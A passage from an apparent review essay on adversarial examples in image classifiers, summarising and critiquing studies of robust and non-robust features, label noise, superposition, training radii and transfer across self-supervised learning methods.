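γ(ε) = 0.8 − ε

and a break-even radius of 0.8, the most that any linear feature of this data can reach. The sign of the average does even better. Every number in a white image is at least 0.9, so no perturbation smaller than 0.9 can make the average negative, and the sign keeps its robust usefulness of 0.8 up to that radius. Nakkiran calls this linear classifier perfectly robust, meaning that it always gets the colour right. It still disagrees with the 10% of labels that are wrong.

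Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 changed the network's prediction on almost every test image. Training for only one pass through the data gave a robust network.

The failure requires both label noise and pixel noise. If all the labels matched the colours, the network could fit them with a boundary halfway between black and white. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, and the network could not fit the wrong labels because no function can give different answers to identical inputs. Pixel noise makes each image unique, which lets the network memorise the wrong labels. Nakkiran suggests that the network learns the colour boundary early on, and that driving the training error close to zero afterwards requires a function with steep slopes, which destroys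 the robustness.

A classifier can memorise the exceptions without failing at radius 0.01, though. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel value, but each image has 3,072 values, so the largest difference is almost always close to 0.2. The nearest two images with opposite labels in a sample of this size should be about 0.19 apart in ℓ∞ distance. A classifier could therefore follow the colour everywhere except in a small ball around each wrongly labelled training image. It would fit every training label and remain robust at radius 0.01 on those images and on nearly all new ones. The ResNet-18 fitted the same labels but was far less robust.

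Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that ordinary networks stay robust on the squares if there is no label noise or overfitting, and took this as further evidence that the dataset matters. The dataset does matter here, but it contributes wrong labels instead of predictive patterns. Less overfitting would solve the problem, as their World 1 predicts.

Under the 2019 definition, the overfitted network is still a useful non-robust feature if it labels most unaltered images correctly. This is one reason Nakkiran, who considers that definition vacuous, says only that the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable *intrinsic* definition.

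### What other networks see in an attacked image

Nakkiran's attack shows that errors specific to one network exist but not how often ordinary attacks cause them. Crawford and colleagues call these errors adversarial bugs and use an ensemble to estimate how common they are. For each network under attack, they train four others in the same way from different random starting weights and average the class probabilities that the four assign to an image. They then compare the averages for the original image x and the attacked image x′:

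JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / (average JS between unaltered images of the two classes)

Here f̃ is the ensemble's average output and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator uses pairs of natural images, one from the original class and one from the class that the attack produced. It corrects for the larger distances that confident networks give between any two classes. A JS_Δ near 0 means that the attack barely changes the ensemble's output, and a value of 1 means that it changes the output as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would.

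The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn much the same features, so a perturbation that affects only one of them cannot have changed those features much. Crawford and colleagues accept that this may fail where results vary a lot between training runs, and that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum. The assumption can also fail less visibly. If only one network happened to learn a useful feature, the method would misclassify it as a bug. It would also misclassify a weakness as a feature if all the networks shared it for some other reason.

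They checked the measure by attacking test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 and then applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The network had seen such alterations in training, so the features it learned should mostly survive them, and so should an attack that works through those features. Ordinary attacked images kept their target label in 95.1% of cases. Images from Nakkiran's attack kept it in only 3.9%, and in 85.7% the network went back to predicting the true class. This does not make random alterations a reliable defence, because the perturbations in both attacks were computed without taking them into account.

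The table gives, for each CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful PGD attacks that have a JS_Δ below 0.10, with robust accuracy in brackets. SAM, the method used to train one of the networks, is explained below.

| Network | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% (66.5%) | 39.6% (3.7%) | 14.5% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.7%) |
| Trained with SAM | 27.8% (79.1%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) |
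| Trained on robustified images | not given | 40.3% (42.2%) | 30.9% (9.3%) | 9.6% (2.0%) |
| Adversarially trained | not given | not given | 42.8% (78.8%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |

On the ordinary network, most successful attacks at 1/255 are bugs, but at 8/255 almost none are. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a non-robust feature, and that PGD tends to reverse features instead once the radius allows it. The share of bugs also falls on the adversarially trained network, but at larger radii, from 24.5% at 16/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

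These shares describe only the adversarial examples that PGD finds, not all those that exist. Any bug available at a small radius is also available at a larger one, because the larger ball contains the smaller. At 8/255, where PGD produced almost no bugs, Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time without fooling other networks. The shares also count only successful attacks, and few attacks succeed at 1/255. As a share of all test images, bugs rise from roughly a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, then fall to almost none at larger radii.

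Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low even after the worst small change to its *weights*. These networks resist weak attacks somewhat better, and other researchers had suggested that SAM makes them learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this by measuring how large a perturbation must be to fool a network when the attack follows the ensemble's gradients, which forces it to use shared features. The average ℓ2 size was 0.38 for the ordinary network, 0.38 for the SAM network and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. SAM therefore left the shared features as fragile as before and mainly removed bugs. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2% and raised robust accuracy from 47.7% to 64.0%.

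Robust accuracy can thus improve while the features stay just as fragile. This is a practical reason to distinguish the two weaknesses, which γ(ε) for the whole classifier cannot do.

### Non-robust features in the robustified images

Only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on robustified images had a JS_Δ below 0.10, so most of them worked through features that its sister networks shared, and those features must have been non-robust. Crawford and colleagues had expected that the network's robust accuracy might be low because the rebuilt images teach robust features but give no protection against bugs. This result is evidence against that explanation.

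As a further check, they rebuilt the training images again, this time matching the activations of the network trained on robustified images. A rebuilt image comes to look like the image whose activations it copies if those activations come from an adversarially trained network, but still looks like the image the search started from if they come from an ordinary one. The second round of images mostly resembled their starting images, so the network trained on robustified images seems to have learned much the same kind of features as an ordinary network. This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the measured distances.

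Crawford and colleagues attribute the result to how robust features are built. A robust feature can be a combination of useful non-robust ones, such as the average of a thousand weak inputs under an ℓ2 adversary. An image that contains the combination also contains its parts. A dataset can make certain features predictive without determining how a network will compute them, so a network trained in the ordinary way can learn the parts or combine them in a more fragile way.

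This weakens one conclusion from the 2019 experiments, that the robustified dataset isolates robust features, although the partial robustness that it gives is real.

### Interference inside the network

Besides label noise and overfitting, a network's limited room for storing features may also cause errors that do not depend on predictive patterns. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of them must share directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that vulnerability to attack rises with the number of features per dimension, but left open how much superposition matters in practice.

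Errors can arise when classes share dimensions. Suppose an input consists of four numbers, each the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A two-dimensional layer stores classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions along one axis and classes 2 and 4 as opposite directions along the other. The score for class 1 is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4.

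| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Evidence after an attack with ε = 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Score after the attack | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.58 | −0.62 |

After the attack, class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network outputs class 2. Half of the shift comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which is irrelevant to whether class 1 or class 2 is correct. With four dimensions, each score could equal the evidence for its class, and any perturbation that changed the output would also change the true class.

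Such errors fit neither of the two worlds neatly. As in World 1, the network gives weight to something that does not help it decide. But reducing overfitting would not remove that weight, because the network needs the shared directions to represent all four classes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied larger versions of this task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They derived the best attack from the angles between the stored directions. PGD found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction as this attack, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

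Their account also gives a different reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, each network arranged the classes in its own way, and attacks transferred to another network 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data made all the networks arrange the classes in nearly the same way, 98% transferred. An attack can therefore transfer because networks share an arrangement, even if the attack works partly through evidence for unrelated classes. The ensemble distance of Crawford and colleagues would count such an attack as a change to features of the data, so a high JS_Δ is weaker evidence that an attack uses a useful feature than a low JS_Δ is that it exploits a bug.

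In image classifiers, the evidence is strongest where compression is severe. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target, and correlated the predictions with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, it was 0.14 under mild weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 under strong weight decay, which compresses the representation into fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but do not conclude that vulnerability requires it.

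*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* makes the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In its toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. The correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

The paper studies a real network, a ResNet-18, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With the number of entries fixed, the autoencoders described the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which the paper takes as a sign of less interference. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating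 many overlapping features. But attacked images also produce activations unlike those of natural images, and that alone might make an autoencoder need more entries.

The paper acknowledges that these measures are proxies. Nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changes, so the experiments cannot show how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. Some of the toy results are also puzzling. Networks with the same overall superposition but different arrangements of features differed in robustness, and robustness temporarily improved when the features were close to the opposite-pair arrangement used in the four-class example.

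Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, though it should if superposition were the main cause. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's total activation is spread over the dictionary entries and converted this into an effective number of features. In networks trained on two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled that number. With ten classes it cut the number by up to 60%, although networks with enough units still gained features.

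In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Robustness improved while superposition increased in part of the network, which is hard to reconcile with superposition being the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues caution that their measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is better suited to comparing networks than to counting features. The two studies also measure different things, and a layer can hold more features in total while each image activates only a few of them and is easier to describe.

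## Networks trained at a range of radii

The definitions sort features at one chosen radius, so they can split features into robust and non-robust groups however the features' break-even radii are spread. If networks learn two separate kinds of feature, those radii should form two clusters, and networks trained at any radius in the gap between the clusters should rely on much the same features. If the radii instead form a continuous range, a network should lose some features with every increase in the training radius, and no radius is a natural place to divide the features.

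Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon produced some of the most detailed evidence on this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ten ℓ2 radii from 0 to 1. They mainly wanted to know how robust and non-robust features are related, but their results also bear on whether there are two kinds of feature.

### Test sets rebuilt from each network

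They used each network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 test images, with the method Ilyas and colleagues had used for the robustified dataset. To make each rebuilt image, they started from a random test image, changed it until the network's activations were close to those for another test image, and gave it that other image's label. A set built with a network trained at radius 1/4 should therefore keep only features that survive training at that radius. The set built with an ordinary network (radius 0) keeps mostly fragile features.

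The table gives the 2021 accuracies of four networks on the original test images and on seven of the ten rebuilt sets. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Network tested | Original | 0 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 79.9% | 79.0% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.5 | 86.5% | 9.93% | 11.1% | 18.2% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
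| Random-target | 46.8% | 38.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed-target | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The ordinary network's scores show how much information in each set a normal classifier can use. The adversarially trained network's scores are a check that the sets built at small radii contain no features robust at 0.5, and on the radius-0 set it does no better than guessing. Its score of 86.5% on the radius-1/2 set equals its score on the original images, probably because that set was built using the same network, so this figure mainly shows that the search works.

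The last two networks learned from random-target and fixed-target images attacked at radius 0.5. The random-target network should rely mainly on non-robust features, and the fixed-target network controls for any robust features that leaked into the random labels.

### Two kinds or a gradation

The first two rows support a gradation. The adversarially trained network's score climbs from 11.1% on the 1/32 set to 86.5% on the 1/2 set, with no single jump. The networks trained at 1/16 and 1/8 must therefore use many features that the network trained at 0.5 ignores. The ordinary network's score peaks at 1/32 and then falls at every step. The researchers suggest that networks trained at larger radii ignore more useful features, including some that are robust at smaller radii, so the rebuilt images contain fewer features that an ordinary network can use.

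Two kinds of feature could still produce smooth changes like these. Adversarial training rewards a positive weight on a feature in proportion to γ(ε), which falls continuously as ε grows, so a network trained at an intermediate radius might give both kinds some weight, with the balance shifting gradually as the radius increases. The random-target row also looks more like two levels than a gradual decline, dropping from 38.8% to 26.2% by radius 1/32 and changing little after 1/16. This may be because the PGD attack has the most effect when it changes the most fragile features, so a network trained on its images will have learned mainly those.

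### How much the low scores can prove

The paper uses the last two rows to argue that robust and non-robust features are *entangled*, meaning they respond to overlapping patterns in the image. A network that has learned only non-robust features should fail on images where only robust features predict the label, unless the two kinds of feature overlap. Both networks scored above 10% on every set.

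Most of the sets don't test this properly. The relabelled images came from attacks at radius 1/2, so "non-robust" here means non-robust at 1/2. A feature with a break-even radius of 0.2 is non-robust at 1/2 but robust at 1/16, so it can remain in the 1/16 set. A network that learned it would do well on that set without any entanglement. Only the sets for 1/2 and 1 avoid this problem, where the scores are 23.4% and 21.4% with random targets and 14.3% and 13.2% with fixed targets.

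Leakage could account for the random-target scores, which are no higher than the 23.5% that Goh's robust linear features gave on ordinary test images. The fixed-target scores of 13% and 14% are harder to explain by leakage, because they are about twice what Goh's features gave with fixed targets. They are closer to chance than the random-target scores, but a network that relied on the misleading robust features should score below 10%.

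The test set has 10,000 images, so sampling error on a score near 10% is about 0.3 percentage points, and even 11.1% is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images. But retraining the same network, or rebuilding the test set with a different network, could easily move a score by more than a point, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures. It also describes the fixed-target scores as falling with the radius, but in the table they reach their minimum at 1/8 and then rise. I think this row is moderate evidence that some entanglement exists and very weak evidence of how much.

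The researchers repeated the experiment on nine groups of ImageNet classes, where the fixed-target network scored between 18% and 25% on the rebuilt sets. They put chance at 11.1%, which looks too low because dogs make up more than half of the classes. If the test images follow the same proportions, the starting image and the image whose label it receives belong to the same group about 37% of the time, so a network could score well by recognising the starting image. An adversarially trained network probably did this, because it scored 41.9% on the radius-0 set, where its CIFAR-10 counterpart had scored 9.93%. Without a breakdown by class, the fixed-target network's scores are weak evidence about entanglement.

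### Small parts of larger patterns

The paper distinguishes three types of feature. Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog. Type B features are non-robust and respond to small, highly predictive parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Type C features are also non-robust but respond to artefacts of the dataset that are unrelated to those patterns. The researchers conclude that ordinary networks learn many type B features. On this view, an adversarial perturbation may look like noise because it alters the small parts without changing the larger pattern.

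This would also explain why, as Crawford and colleagues found, a network trained on robustified images still relies on non-robust features.

The 2019 definitions do not distinguish type B from type C. Suppose an adversarially trained network receives 1,001 weak inputs like those of Tsipras and colleagues but uses only the average of the first 1,000. Against an ℓ2 adversary of radius 1, that average is a robust feature, while each input on its own is a useful non-robust feature. Inputs 1 and 1,001 have the same usefulness, 0.094, and the same curve γ(ε), although only input 1 contributes to the average.

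Suppose we rebuild images so that this average matches the average of a target image. Gradient descent moves each of the first 1,000 inputs by the same amount. Input 1 moves with the average and keeps nearly all its usefulness. Input 1,001 stays as it was in the starting image, so its usefulness on the rebuilt images is zero. Input 1 is type B and input 1,001 is type C, but their scores under the definitions are identical at every radius.

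Usefulness and robust usefulness are each averages of one feature's values, so knowing both for every feature would not show which features change together. Measuring entanglement requires at least two features at a time. For instance, one could measure how much one feature changes under the smallest perturbation that raises another by a given amount. The paper introduces a separate term, "pattern", for the information in the image that a feature responds to, and states its hypothesis in terms of patterns.

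### Transfer from slightly robust networks

If ordinary networks pick up different small parts of the same patterns, they may share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares some with all of them. Attacks computed on the slightly robust network should then transfer better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this on ImageNet with source networks trained at ten ℓ2 radii from 0 to 5. They perturbed 1,000 images, each towards a chosen wrong class, and counted how often another network predicted that class. The table shows results for four of the attacked networks. VGG16 and DenseNet121 are convolutional, like the source networks. ViT is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

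| Network attacked | Source radius 0 | Source radius 0.1 | Source radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Transfer was highest at a source radius of about 0.1 for convolutional networks and at a larger radius for transformers. It fell at radii beyond these.

To test whether the networks share features, Springer and colleagues perturbed one image until its activations in the source network resembled those of a second image. They then measured how similar the two images' activations were in another network. For ViT, the average cosine similarity was 0.066 with an ordinary source network, 0.206 with one trained at radius 0.5 and 0.086 with one trained at radius 5. Attacks from an ordinary network can thus change another network's answer while barely shifting most of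 its features in the same direction, which suggests that such transfer relies on a few very vulnerable features. Springer and colleagues think that transfer falls at larger radii because the source network ignores features that ordinary networks rely on. Consistent with this, attacks on networks trained at radius 3 kept becoming more successful as the source radius increased.

On CIFAR-10, similarity peaked at smaller radii, mostly 0.03 to 0.05, compared with roughly 0.1 to 1 on ImageNet. Much of the difference may come from image size. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 49 times as many pixel values, so an ℓ2 radius seven times as large gives the same change per value.

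A gradation would produce this steady rise and fall, but it can also be explained without reference to kinds of feature. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) attribute it to two properties of the source network: smoothness, meaning how little the loss curves around an image, and gradient similarity, meaning how closely the directions that raise the loss agree between the source network and the attacked one. They trained networks at a range of radii, with three random seeds each. Smoothness improved quickly at small radii and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined throughout. They conjecture that the gain in smoothness dominates at small radii and the loss of gradient similarity at large ones, and support this with a lower bound on transfer that rises with both properties.

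The decline in gradient similarity seems to conflict with the claim that slightly robust networks share more features with ordinary ones. Both measurements may be right, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny step, whereas Springer and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255 to each pixel value.

Another result suggests that smoothness is at least part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also computed attacks on networks trained with SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation). In one CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, attacks fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time when computed on an ordinary network, 87.8% when computed on an adversarially trained network, and 97.5% when computed on one trained with SAM. Crawford and colleagues found that SAM leaves the features that networks share as fragile as before, so better transfer does not require more robust features. Transfer is therefore weaker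 evidence for a gradation than the rebuilt test sets are.

### Later measurements

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of networks trained at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the reconstruction error fell steadily as the radius increased. This trend fits a gradation among features, but four radii are few, and the error is measured over a whole layer rather than for each feature. The error would also fall steadily if networks gradually moved weight from one kind of feature to another.

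In their 2026 study of image corruptions, Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring a distribution. They calculated, at several thresholds, the share of features in each part of a network that stayed stable. The share was high in the early layers and shrank with depth, most sharply at the strictest thresholds. The number of features that count as robust therefore depends heavily on the threshold, as expected if stability varies by degrees. But a feature's stability under fog and noise is weak evidence of its break-even radius.

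Crawford and colleagues measured how the make-up of PGD attacks shifts as the radius grows. This shift is also gradual, though it concerns attacks and not single features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* compares only two radii, too few to show whether a change is gradual or abrupt.

A more direct test would train networks at many radii, estimate the break-even radius of each unit in the second-to-last layer, and look for a gap in the distribution of those estimates. None of these studies does this. Elimadi's toy experiment included no inputs of intermediate amplitude, so it could not have shown whether features fall into two kinds or vary gradually.

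## The same features under other learning tasks

Nearly all the networks described so far learned by predicting class labels. A feature's usefulness, E[y·f(x)], depends only on the feature and the dataset, not on the task a network is trained for. But a network trained on a different task may ignore a feature that predicts the label very well. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), tested how far this happens with non-robust features and concluded that these features are not "really useful".

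### Features as filters

Li and colleagues redefine a feature as a filter g, which turns one image into another, for example by keeping only edges or textures. To score a filter under a learning method T, they train an encoder on the filtered images. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation. They then fit a linear classifier p to the representations, and the filter's usefulness is the accuracy of the best such classifier:

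U(g, D, T) = max over p of E[ 1{ p(f_T(x)) = y } ]

Here f_T is the encoder that method T produces from the filtered images, and x is an unfiltered image. Some methods do worse than others even on ordinary images, so Li and colleagues divide each score by the same method's score without a filter and call the result relative usefulness. A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across all methods.

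They use four methods:

- Supervised learning trains the network to predict each image's label.
- Contrastive learning trains it to give similar representations to two randomly altered copies of the same image, and different ones to copies of different images.
- Masked-image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in from the rest.
- Diffusion adds random noise to images and trains the network to remove it.

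Only supervised learning uses labels to train the encoder. The other three tasks are self-supervised, and labels are used only to fit the linear classifier.

Under the 2019 definition, a fixed function, such as the value of one pixel, has a usefulness even if nobody trains a network. Li and colleagues are therefore only roughly right to describe the 2019 definitions as the special case in which T is supervised learning.

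### Scores under the four methods

Li and colleagues made robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The robustified images match the activations of an adversarially trained supervised network, and the non-robust images match those of an ordinary supervised network. The table gives the relative usefulness of each version.

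| Dataset and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion | Lowest, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.134 |

The published lowest scores for Tiny-ImageNet, 0.672 and 0.134, don't match the rows they summarize, where the lowest values are 0.691 and 0.074. With either pair, robust features keep most of their value under every method, while non-robust features lose most of theirs once the encoder learns without labels.

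They keep some of it. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a score of 0.307 beats guessing if the method reaches more than about 33% on ordinary images. In an appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a contrastive network classifies 78.51% of ordinary images correctly, so the contrastive score of 0.433 would correspond to an accuracy of about 34%. Some of this accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the images, as Goh found for random targets.

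The networks also differ in architecture. Masked-image modelling used a transformer, and diffusion used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again. Architecture cannot explain the whole drop, because the supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNets.

### Pictures that have nothing to do with their labels

The robust and non-robust images differ in how much the search could change them, as well as in the features they keep. Li and colleagues set no limit for the robustified images but kept each non-robust image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of its starting image. A robustified image labelled "frog" therefore looks like a frog, while a non-robust one still looks like the photograph the search started from, perhaps a truck. A method that uses no labels will mostly learn to represent the truck, which doesn't help a linear classifier predict "frog".

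The perturbation is also a tiny part of the image. A change of size 0.5 spread over 3,072 numbers has a mean square of about 0.00008. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, that is roughly 0.13% of their variance. A network trained to fill in patches or remove noise would have almost the same error if it ignored the perturbation.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 at random, independent of the label y, and the second is 0.01y, with both labels equally common. The second number has a usefulness of 1 and a break-even radius of 0.01. A linear network trained to compress each input to a single number and reconstruct the input with the least squared error keeps the first number, because dropping it would add 1 to the average error, while dropping the second adds only 0.0001. A classifier that sees only this compressed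 representation can do no better than guessing, whereas a network trained on the labels would use the second number and make no errors.

So U depends on whether a method keeps a pattern, and ρ only on whether the pattern predicts the label.

The scores also depend on which images the linear classifier learns from. The formula for U uses the best classifier on the original dataset, but Li and colleagues describe training each classifier on the same constructed images as its encoder. For a method that doesn't use labels, the non-robust set is close to an ordinary collection of photographs, so an encoder trained on it should work quite well with a classifier trained on the correctly labelled originals. The low scores therefore fit the described experiment much better than the formula.

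### Features taken from self-supervised networks

The non-robust images came from supervised networks, so they may hold only the fragile patterns that supervised networks use. This alone doesn't explain the drop, because the robustified images also came from a supervised network and transferred well. But results in the appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* suggest that it contributes. The researchers extracted non-robust features from self-supervised networks and trained new networks on them with each method. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

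| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 22.18% | 41.80% | 14.33% | 11.91% |
| Masked-image network | 14.11% | 9.29% | 32.80% | 21.78% |
| Diffusion network | 12.47% | 9.86% | 18.25% | 39.41% |

Each set of features works best under the method it came from. The researchers see this as further evidence that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method. The result fits equally well with the idea that the dataset contains many fragile, predictive patterns and each method picks up a different selection. If so, supervised features score poorly under contrastive learning partly because of how they were extracted. That effect may be small, since contrastive learning gets 41.80% from its own features and about 34% from supervised ones.

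The results were less consistent when the search started from random noise instead of a photograph. Features from the contrastive network scored 60.02% under contrastive learning, but features from the masked-image network scored only slightly higher under masked-image modeling (22.19%) than under contrastive learning (21.65%).

The low supervised scores in the table are weak evidence about the data, because the masked-image features come from a search for perturbations that help a network reconstruct a target picture, which may have little to do with the picture's class.

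Self-supervised networks are also fragile. Those that Li and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had robust accuracies between 0.22% and 3.41% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that networks pre-trained on ImageNet that are more vulnerable there also tend to be more vulnerable when a linear classifier reuses their representations for another task. Attacks computed for each image cut the performance of MoCoV3, a contrastive method, by 54% on ImageNet and 56% in the linear evaluation. A network can evidently acquire such weaknesses without labels, but we can't tell from these figures whether the weaknesses come from predictive patterns or from bugs.

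Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture. How poorly they transfer depends on the attack. In the appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, attacking the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed an image's representation away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.20%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. The researchers accept that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

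### Robustified data under a stronger attack

Li and colleagues also retested how much robustness networks gain from training on robustified images. The table gives the robust accuracy of supervised networks trained in the ordinary way on robustified CIFAR-10, under PGD and under AutoAttack.

| Network used to rebuild the images | Radius of the attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
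| Robust to ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ2, 0.5 | 15.71% | 3.65% |
| Robust to ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.36% | 0.54% |
| Robust to ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ2, 0.5 | 13.96% | 5.03% |
| Robust to ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.63% | 3.52% |

They suspect gradient masking, in which a network's gradients point PGD in unhelpful directions even though harmful perturbations exist nearby. Ilyas and colleagues ran longer PGD attacks, but these don't rule out masking, because extra steps help little if the gradients point the wrong way.

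The size of the collapse is uncertain because the 3.65% in the table is hard to reconcile with another comparison by the same researchers. In that comparison, random flips and crops during training raised a robustified network's accuracy under an ℓ2 AutoAttack from 8.24% to 19.49%.

Training on robustified images did not clearly make self-supervised networks more robust than training on ordinary images. With perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy went from 0.22% with ordinary images to 0.23% with robustified images for contrastive networks, from 2.33% to 2.73% for masked-image networks, and from 3.41% to 2.54% for diffusion networks.

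Some adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks compute features that survive attack. Scionis and colleagues found that these networks keep about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that there is no evidence for robust features in real datasets. Their weaker conclusion is that no one can extract such features. Attempts to pass the features on through images have failed, perhaps because a network trained on robustified images still learns fragile features, as Crawford and colleagues found.

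### From poor transfer to "not real"

Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to the training images of one class. A supervised network learns to rely on the mark, even though it is not a real property of the class. The comparison fails because non-robust features help to classify unaltered test photographs, whereas the mark predicts the class only in images where someone has added it.

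Taking the lowest score over all methods is a demanding test, because adding a method can lower a feature's score but never raise it. A contrastive network trained on randomly recoloured copies of each image would learn to ignore colour. Colour would then score poorly on this test, even though it helps distinguish a frog from a ship.

Poor transfer therefore does not contradict the 2019 definition, which does not cover other tasks. Ilyas and colleagues had presented adversarial vulnerability as a consequence of supervised learning, and Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some models might never learn these features. But the scores do rule out a looser reading, in which a "useful" feature carries information that any good learner would pick up.

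### Drones and everything else

Changing the classes can matter as much as changing the training method. In one-class classification, a network must recognise one kind of object and reject all others, including kinds it has never seen. In the purest version, every training example has the label +1, so E[y·f(x)] is the average of f(x). That average is zero for every feature after scaling, so no feature is useful. Training therefore does not favour fragile patterns that separate the class from others, and the network can learn one only by accident.

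*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* studies a milder version. Its classifiers learned from 328 images of drones and 328 of birds, bald eagles and airliners. The test images also included seven kinds of non-drone, such as airships and jeeps, that were not in the training set. The study keeps the 2019 formulas but lets the distribution they are applied to differ from the training distribution. A pattern that separates drones from airliners may be useless for separating drones from jeeps.

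The researchers trained a classifier on top of each of three fixed networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They then made random-target versions of the training and test images and trained a second classifier on the new training images. They scored the classifiers by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score about the share of drones in the test set.

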